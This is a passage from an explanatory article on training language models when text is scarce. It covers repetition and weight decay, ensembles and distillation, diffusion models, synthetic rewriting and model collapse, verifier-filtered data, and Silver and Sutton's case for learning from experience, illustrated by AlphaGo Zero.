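| Usual weight decay, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 |

Each model in the tuned ensemble was trained for more epochs with less weight decay, which made the individual models worse but their average better. To reach a loss of 3.17 with the usual method, a developer would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much text. Only the 3.75 figure was measured, and the rest are extrapolations.

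Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but distillation can avoid most of it by training a small model to imitate a larger model or an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

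The team also tried these methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Much of this reduction in data came from better settings, and the team did not retune the run on 73 billion. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Repeating the text added only 1.3 points, and combining eight models added another 4.8.

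Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%, but made models worse when they trained for only one epoch. The stronger decay helps once a developer has much more compute than text. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, it lowered perplexity from 18.16 to 16.63.

The batch size, which is the amount of text processed before each update of the parameters, matters as well. Developers like large batches because many chips can work on them at once. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98, probably because the updates became noisier and memorization harder. Min then split the documents into different sequences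 in every epoch and changed how the model stores and regularizes its representations of tokens, which brought the best run to 32 epochs and a loss of 2.95.

### Hiding part of the text

An ordinary language model predicts the next token from left to right, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. Because different tokens are hidden each time, the same text gives the diffusion model a new problem in every epoch. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models perform better than ordinary ones on repeated data, given enough compute. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the same at a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook an ordinary one after processing about 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 150 epochs over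 10 billion tokens of Python code.

Later work suggests that most of this advantage comes from hiding tokens, and that ordinary models can catch up with enough regularization. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached this conclusion by training ordinary models with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed it with models of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. Strong weight decay removed this large gap, bringing the losses to 3.48 and 3.42. The comparison is not exact, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss.

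Xu and colleagues then applied the useful part of diffusion to ordinary training. Their model predicts the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model that already used strong weight decay, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this matches the gain from training on about 1.3 times as much unique text. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also rose from 45% to 55%, but this is weak evidence of greater ability because guessing gives about 50%.

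### Larger models on fixed text

Instead of repeating the text, a developer can train a larger model on it. Villalobos and colleagues expect the gain to match that of about a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off, and the standard scaling law shows why. With the corrected constants, a model with 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion training tokens has 0.0125 added to its loss by its limited size and 0.0105 by its limited data. An infinitely large model would remove only the 0.0125. With unlimited fresh text, a developer could reach the same loss by using about 80 times as much compute on a larger model and more data.

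The gains shrink quickly as the model grows. Making it 10 times as large removes 55% of the 0.0125, and making it 100 times as large removes 80%.

This calculation leaves out overfitting, which kept the larger models in Kim and colleagues' experiments from improving until the researchers raised the weight decay. But the plateau comes from a particular way of training, not from the text itself. Ensembles in the same experiments went below the limit for a single model, so they might do so at 300 trillion tokens too.

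### From small experiments to frontier models

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar saving throughout that range. If the fivefold saving also held at the frontier, it would equal nearly two years of growth in training datasets, which have historically grown 2.4-fold a year. But DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000 times the size of the study's largest dataset.

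The small experiments also simulate a much more severe data shortage than developers face today. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 20 training tokens for each parameter, while Kim and colleagues' largest model had one unique token for every seven parameters. Methods that help greatly under those conditions may do little for frontier models until model sizes have grown far faster than datasets.

Even at small scale, the best number of epochs varies widely with the training method. Chai and Xiong's models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters did best after about four epochs on 1 billion tokens. Min's model, which was similar in size and trained on the same amount of text, did best after 32. The datasets differed, but so did the regularization, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout. Four epochs is a good rule for ordinary training, but models trained in other ways can benefit from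 many more.

Small models can help developers narrow down how many times to repeat a text when training a larger model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on mathematical text mixed with general web text. At 50 million parameters, 16 epochs over the mathematical text beat 8. At 520 million, 8 epochs beat 16 in all twelve pairs of runs, while using half as many training tokens. A formula fitted to the smallest models picked 4, which was too few. For medical papers and court cases, Wang and Kanamori instead used the small models to pick three candidate counts. Both times, the three included the best of the seven counts they tested at 520 million parameters.

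Nearly all the research on repetition used dense models, which use every parameter on every token. The results are harder to carry over to the largest models, because many of these, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at equal compute. With 80 million active parameters, repetition began to harm mixtures of experts at 4 epochs and dense models at 8, and by 32 epochs mixtures of experts had lost their usual advantage. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, which in the largest models is many times the active number. Strong regularization restored the advantage even beyond 64 epochs, though no method fully made up for the missing text.

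Training time could become an obstacle before overfitting does. Min extrapolated the small-batch results to a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, as an illustration, not a forecast. The best run would take about 214 epochs. On 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips, it would last 22.6 years, because its 340 million updates have to happen one after another. Larger batches would shorten the run, but in Min's experiments they also raised the lowest loss a model could reach.

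## Can models write their own training text?

A developer can have a language model restate a text in new words and train on both versions, rather than repeat the original. The restated version is synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or program produces. Some developers now use it on a very large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing the training data for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those were rewritten web text.

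When a model rewrites a document, the facts come from the original and the model supplies new wording. A model can also write a new document from a short prompt, such as a few keywords, in which case most of the content comes from what it learned in training. Some projects combine the two methods. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, describes how models turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Models trained only on this material came within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests, with at least 80 times fewer training tokens. They did much worse on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps, because the articles could not supply it.

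Training on a model's raw output, without source documents or quality checks, is much riskier, especially when each new model is trained on the previous one's output. Most of the alarming experiments on synthetic data test this practice.

### Rewriting a page

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example of rewriting. A web page explains that the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinions, came out of American military work in the 1950s and 1960s. A program puts the page into a prompt with an instruction to turn it into questions and answers. The rewriting model then produces a question about the method's origin and an answer that names the military, the country and the decades.

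The rewrite keeps the fact but changes the prediction problem. A model trained on the original page learns to predict "1950s" in the middle of a sentence about history, while one trained on the rewrite learns to predict it in reply to a question, which is closer to how people will use the model. A different instruction could turn the same page into a summary or a tutorial. Yu and Xiong also have the rewriter rephrase pages without changing their format, which corrects the grammar and removes stray words left by web scraping.

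Yu and Xiong use reinforcement learning to train the rewriter, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source. This discourages it from adding facts from its earlier training, even true ones, such as that the method came from the RAND Corporation, when they aren't on the page. For questions and answers, a small judge model decides whether the output is faithful, and it was right on 95% of its validation examples. Two other rewards favor well-written text and text that the model in training has not yet absorbed.

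Yu and Xiong tested this on models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, giving each a tenth of the text that the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule recommends. Adding rewrites made the text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition alone did. They conclude that developers have underused human text, not exhausted it. But their rewriter started from an existing model trained on far more text than the few billion tokens in the experiment. The faithfulness reward limits how much of that outside knowledge enters the rewrites, but a judge that is right 95% of the time can't exclude all of it.

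### How rare things disappear

Suppose a collection of 100 short stories has 60 about dogs, 39 about cats and one about a tortoise. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new stories, each with a 1% chance of being about a tortoise. The chance that none of them is about a tortoise is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, and the next model learns only from the new stories, it will give tortoises a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring them back.

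If exactly one tortoise story survives, the next generation has the same 37% risk of losing it. Chance may also produce two or three, which makes the tortoise safer for a while. But over many generations the losses add up, because a topic cannot return once it has disappeared. The probability that the tortoise has vanished is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Eventually every story is about the same animal, though that takes well over a hundred generations on average.

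A larger sample protects the tortoise but not rarer topics. In a million stories, a topic with a 1% share is safe, but one that appears only once still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

This is model collapse in its simplest form, since each model in the example learns perfectly and the stories lose variety through sampling alone. Real models also make errors, which the next generation learns. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define early collapse as the loss of rare material, and late collapse as the stage when a model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

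For their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write another 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process. One test prompt was about medieval church architecture. The first model continued it with a muddled passage about churches. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

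When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Their use of beam search to generate text may also have sped up the collapse, because it looks for the most probable continuation and passes over unusual ones that ordinary sampling would sometimes produce.

### Keeping the original data

Developers don't normally throw away old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one series of models, and were added to the original collection and all later ones in the other.

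With replacement, the loss on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. A growing pile also means more training data, so the team ran a further test in which a fully synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. The original stories therefore mattered, not just the quantity of text. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of a fixed reference collection more than the value of human writing.)

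A simple statistical model explains the difference. Suppose that fitting a model to the original data produces one unit of error. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds another unit, and after 100 generations the error is 100. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pile in generation n, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/n². The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

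However many generations follow, the error never exceeds 1.64 units.

A bounded error can still be large enough to matter. In the same study, models that generated images of faces slowly got worse even with accumulation, and stopped producing details such as glasses. Averages can hide this kind of damage, so *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts how likely a model is to lose most of its coverage of a particular rare group.

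Some researchers remain more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Much of this disagreement comes from how "collapse" is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing, while the review uses it for any decline as synthetic data builds up. A small share of poor synthetic text can make a model worse than human text alone would, without causing its error to keep growing.

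Developers still have the archives they collected before AI-written pages became common, so they can avoid the conditions tested in the replacement experiments. New knowledge is harder to protect. If models write most of the text about a recent event, developers can't use older human-written text to correct the models' errors about it.

### How much rewritten text to use

The collapse experiments followed many generations of small models, but a developer planning one large training run needs to know whether synthetic text improves that run. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text written by a 7-billion-parameter model: rephrased web pages and new textbook chapters on topics drawn from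 the web.

Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on web text. But a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse results. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds textbooks did worse than web text.

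Kang and colleagues suggest that mixtures work partly because they cover more vocabulary. Loss was high on words that were common in the test material but rare or absent in the training data, and no single kind of training text covered all of them. A rewriter produces clean, regular prose that omits much of the web's odd vocabulary, and the natural text in the mixture restores it.

The speed-up was measured against unfiltered natural text, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which an ordinary filter could also have done. The comparison also leaves out the computing power spent on rewriting.

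Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used filtered educational web pages and included the cost of rewriting. Their estimate of the total compute is

C = 6ND + 4N_rRD

The first term is the usual compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. For each rewritten token, the rewriter uses about 2N_r operations to read the source and another 2N_r to write the new version.

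The rewriter was SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. For a target model with 22 billion parameters and a rewrite share of 32%, rewriting adds less than 2% to the compute needed for training. For a target with 100 million parameters, the same share would take more than three times as much compute as the training itself. This is one reason the best share grows with the compute budget. Roberts and colleagues estimated the best share on Paloma, a broad set of texts, at under 10% for 3 × 10^18 operations and at 32% for 10^22. The larger figure is close to the one-third share in Kang and colleagues' study, which did not count the compute used for rewriting.

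They checked the forecast by training models with 22 billion parameters at 10^22 operations. Of the four shares they tried, 32% gave the lowest loss on Paloma, at 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. Bits per byte is a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The model also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The rewriter's average across all 16 was slightly better, at 0.972.

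So a model can outperform the rewriter it learns from. But the new model had 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter, and the version trained only on natural text already beat the rewriter on 6 of the 16 sources. Rewrites raised that number to 10 and helped most where the natural text was weakest. On programming languages, for example, the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694.

### Can rewriting add information?

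There is a mathematical objection to all of this. Let W be the facts about the world, T a text about them and S a synthetic text made from T alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

Here *I* measures how much information one thing contains about another. No rewrite of the Delphi page can contain more information about the method's history than the page itself does. If the page gives the wrong decade, every faithful rewrite will repeat the mistake.

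The inequality doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a sentence stating them adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it still helps a reader who can't do the factoring. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase it. Its leading example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which reached superhuman strength from the rules of the game alone, although in principle those rules already determine the best moves.

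A text can likewise imply something that a language model fails to learn from it. If one page connects a person to a company and another connects the company to a scandal, a model trained on both can learn each connection and still miss the link between the person and the scandal. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that lists the people, places and ideas in a set of documents and has a model write about how they relate. The paper describes this as rearranging knowledge into a form that is easier to learn. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on 455 million tokens of such text improved accuracy 80% as much as giving the model access to the source documents.

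The objection also assumes that S depends only on T, but in practice most rewriters have been trained on much other text. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, the best share of rewrites for mathematics and code eventually reached 100%. The likely reason is that the rewriter, SmolLM2, had been trained on specialized mathematics and code collections and passed some of that knowledge on in its rewrites, while the natural text consisted of general educational pages.

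DatologyAI (2025) found signs of both effects in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of web text averaged 45.5% on 14 tests. Replacing the second pass with plain summaries of the same text raised the average to 46.7%, which suggests that denser text is easier to learn from. Replacing it with invented continuations of the text gave 46.2%, the same as using 10 billion tokens of fresh web text. The company, which sells data preparation, acknowledges that the model used to write the continuations had been trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment and may have added knowledge from that training.

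Separating the two effects requires a rewriter that has read only the text it will rewrite, and Roberts and colleagues came close to building one. They trained a rewriter on a single pass through 5 billion tokens of web text. To make it follow instructions, they also trained it on 1,000 documents (about 7 million tokens) that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had rewritten. The rewriter then rewrote the 5 billion tokens, and they trained a new model of the same size on both the original text and the rewrites.

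At every size they tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best model trained on the original text alone. For the same text, the best share of rewrites rose with compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 13% with enough compute for 3 passes through the text to 71% with enough for 24. Seven million tokens from a stronger model can contain only a little outside knowledge, so most of the benefit must have come from the 5 billion tokens themselves. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) doesn't use a stronger model. Its text generator learns from pairs of related documents in the training data and writes new documents related to existing ones.

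The advantage of rewriting might be smaller against a better baseline. The models trained only on original text began to overfit after about three passes, whereas Min's heavily regularized model kept improving for 32. Rewriting also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a stronger collection of web text.

### Generate, verify, retrain

Developers can also have a model generate text freely and keep only the text that passes a check. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a process in which a model repeatedly generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the model trains on the accepted ones. The verifier can be a person, a program or a stronger model.

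The analysis uses linear regression, where the mathematics is manageable. The model is trained to estimate a set of true values, θ*, and the verifier has its own estimate of them, θ_c. The verifier accepts only examples that are close enough to what θ_c predicts, and it never gives the model θ_c itself.

The simplest case has a single true value, say 10. From a few noisy measurements, the model estimates 12. It generates many numbers around 12, with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier's estimate is 9, and it accepts anything between 7 and 11. The model takes the average of the accepted numbers as its new estimate and starts again.

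| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.79 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 9.23 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 9.07 | 0.93 |
| After many rounds | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Without the verifier, the average of the generated numbers would have stayed near 12 however many the model produced. The verifier adds information because it accepts or rejects numbers based on a belief the model doesn't have, that the value is near 9. Each decision reveals a little of that belief.

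The first round helps even though the verifier is wrong, because the original estimate depended heavily on luck. With other measurements, the model might have started at 8 instead of 12, and one round of checking would have moved it to 8.71. After that round, the two possible estimates are about 1 apart instead of 4, and both are closer to 10. The verifier reduces variance but adds some bias, and early on the reduction in variance outweighs the bias.

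Later rounds have little luck left to remove, but the pull toward 9 continues. Yi and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's belief after k rounds is at most

ρ^(2k) × (the same distance at the start) + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant below 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise disappears as well, and the model converges to θ_c. With an unbiased verifier, such as an exact check of a known answer, that is the truth. With a slightly biased one, the model improves and then levels off or gets worse. A badly biased verifier can leave it worse than it was at the start. In this model, a stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change where it ends.

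The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then had a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits keep the best 10% of its output in each round. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. The verifier's accept-or-reject decisions alone had passed on much of what it had learned from real images. The gap remained partly because the verifier rejected unusual digits too often, which reduced variety. Verifiers trained on fewer images helped less, and some eventually made the generator worse.

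The team also had a small language model summarize news articles and kept for training the summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. The model's scores rose for several rounds and then leveled off, while training on unfiltered summaries did not clearly help. In this case, the new information came from the human-written summaries.

Making a verifier stricter can increase error, even when the verifier knows the truth exactly. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that this can happen when training updates only some of the model's parameters, because too few examples pass the check. They also found that a moderate amount of randomness in the generated examples can help. If a model's output varies too little, the examples that pass tend to be those it already gets right, so it has little to learn from them.

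## What is experience, and why could it exceed human examples?

Even with a perfect verifier, a model that keeps practicing the same tasks eventually gets them all right and has nothing left to learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that every fixed source of training data has this limit, including human writing. David Silver led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

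1. In fields such as mathematics, programming and science, developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in that data.
3. A learner that keeps improving will outgrow any fixed method of generating data.
4. Further progress therefore requires data that improves along with the learner.

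Silver and Sutton may overstate the shortage. They write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" but give no measurements. Seven months later, Google credited better pretraining for part of Gemini 3's improvement.

Existing text doesn't contain future discoveries, but a model could find some of them, such as new theorems, by reasoning from what is already in textbooks. Reasoning alone can't settle whether an untested drug works, because somebody has to run the trial. Silver and Sutton write that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and that one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world.

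The premise about fixed methods doesn't rule out synthetic data from a model that keeps improving, as long as something checks the data, and such checked attempts already count as experience. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) summarizes the argument by saying that data can keep up with an agent only if it comes from the agent's own experience. But experience doesn't improve automatically. The learner needs harder tasks as it gets better, and rewards that favor the right behavior.

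### Four features of experience

Silver and Sutton expect future systems to differ from chatbots in four ways. First, they would learn from a long stream of events instead of separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, would follow a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months and give advice that might help only later. Second, they would have more ways to act and observe than exchanging text. The health assistant could read data from wearable devices, and other systems could operate computers, telescopes or laboratory robots.

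The assistant's rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from measured consequences such as a change in resting heart rate. Today, an expert often judges advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgment and argue that it keeps a system from discovering strategies the expert doesn't appreciate. Finally, the assistant would plan with a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to an action. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, it could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

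### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The clearest evidence that experience can exceed human examples comes from board games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Lee's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

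AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and calculates a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless.

Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. At every step, the search picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far. The other is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability and shrinks as more simulations try the move.

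Suppose the network prefers move A, but the search finds a strong reply to it. The average value of A falls, and most of the remaining simulations go to B:

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of simulations, π | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

AlphaGo Zero chooses its move according to π, and the same network plays the other side. When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. The training program then goes back to positions from the game and adjusts the network to reduce

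(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the value the network predicted, and the sum covers all moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) If v was 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is 1.14 and would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore makes the network better at predicting both the winner and the search's move probabilities. The better network makes the search stronger, which produces better targets for the next round.

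The second term is the same kind of loss that a language model has in pretraining, but the target is the result of a search instead of the word a person wrote. The search plays much better than the network alone. After a longer training run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

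### Self-play against human examples

DeepMind's first run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. The second used a larger network and produced 29 million games in 40 days. Silver and colleagues compared the results with three programs that had learned from human games.

| Opponent | How it learned | Result for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| The same network trained on human games | Imitation only | Stronger within 24 hours |
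| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | Won 100–0 after 3 days |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Won 89–11 after 40 days |

To train the imitator, the team used nearly the same formula but set π to 1 for the move the human expert had played. The imitator was stronger at first. AlphaGo Zero later became the better player, although the imitator still predicted experts' moves more accurately.

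Human examples don't have to limit a program that goes on to learn from self-play. AlphaGo Master started from human games, then learned from self-play and beat top professionals 60–0 online. It lost to AlphaGo Zero, but the human games may not be why it lost, because it also relied on hand-designed board features.

During its first run, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. However, it was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

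DeepMind then generalized the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 44 million training games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. For the final version of the study, DeepMind trained the Go program for 13 days. That version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports that AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Stockfish used rules for evaluating positions that people had refined over many years, and it examined about 1,000 times as many positions per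 second as AlphaZero.

### Why self-play worked

AlphaGo Zero trained repeatedly on only its own games, much like the practice that ruined the language models in the collapse experiments. But the rules of Go corrected it at every step, through the search and the final result. To preserve variety, its designers also made each search start by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities. The search could then consider a move that the network had almost ruled out, and still reject it if it was bad.

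The program could search ahead because the exact rules let it calculate the position after any sequence of moves. The search gave it a target for every move, whereas the result gave only one piece of information per game. The rules also determined who had won. Even in Go, this took some care, because the scoring rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. For training, DeepMind chose a formal scoring system that works for any final position.

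Playing another game took only computing time, whether AlphaZero won or lost. Its chess training run produced nearly 1,400 games per second. In the final version of the study, 5,000 of Google's specialized chips played the games and 16 newer ones trained the network, so most of the chips were used to produce data.

Self-play also supplied an opponent of the right strength. When two players are equally good, the result of a game carries one bit of information, but when one player wins 99% of the time, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who always plays champions will lose whatever they try, so they learn little from the results. AlphaGo Zero played against the best version of itself so far. A new version could replace that one by winning more than 55% of a 400-game match against it. AlphaZero dropped these matches and always used the latest network for both sides.

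### What ordinary language tasks lack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter that will persuade a landlord to repair the heating. No exact rules determine how the landlord will respond, so the chatbot can't search through possible responses as AlphaGo Zero does. It also can't test 10,000 versions of the letter on the landlord. Even the result of one letter is hard to interpret, because the landlord may have planned the repair anyway, or may fix the heating and then refuse to renew the lease. A second language model could play the landlord and improve along with the first, but the letters might then persuade the model but not landlords.

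Sutton has a similar objection to synthetic data, which he calls "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He argues that the real world is far more complex than any simulation of it, so a system must keep learning from the part of the world it encounters. Javed, his former student, adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Sutton's objection matters much less in Go, whose rules can be simulated exactly. Sutton says that AlphaGo and recent mathematical systems can plan well because people already know how each move or proof step changes the situation.

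Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than letter writing is, because a program can check a formal proof or run a piece of code. DeepMind's AlphaProof has used such checks to learn from its own attempts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing methods did not carry over from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* (2025) warns that skills learned where answers are clearly right or wrong may not transfer to other tasks. AlphaZero is not evidence that they do, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

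### Starting from human text

AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go produces a winner. A language model that began with random text would almost never earn a reward. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing one particular ten-token sentence would be 1 in 10^50. Many sentences might be acceptable, but the model would still have almost no chance of solving a difficult problem. A model that has learned from human text can sometimes succeed, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

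The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends this approach in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He extends Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuel, arguing that civilization could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Fossil fuels were useful even though they will run out, and human text may be too. Patel thinks a general method of learning from scratch will probably win in the end, as it did in Go, but he sees no reason why the first system to reach human-level general ability must do without human data. AlphaGo Master's record supports him on this point.

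Silver and Sutton themselves credit human data with giving models a breadth that the game-playing programs lacked. They want to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

Learning from experience can include learning from people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes contact with humans. They distinguish between an expert who judges a system's cake recipe on paper and a user who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted. Both give opinions, but only the user reports a consequence of the system's advice. Books and conversations can also be part of a system's experience if it seeks them out and then checks whether what it learned works.

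### Sutton's doubts about language models

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton was more skeptical of language models than in the essay he wrote with Silver. He denied that they are a good starting point for learning from experience, arguing that they learn what a person would say, not what would happen if they acted. In his view, they also have no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is right or wrong, so a model can't check what it supposedly knows.

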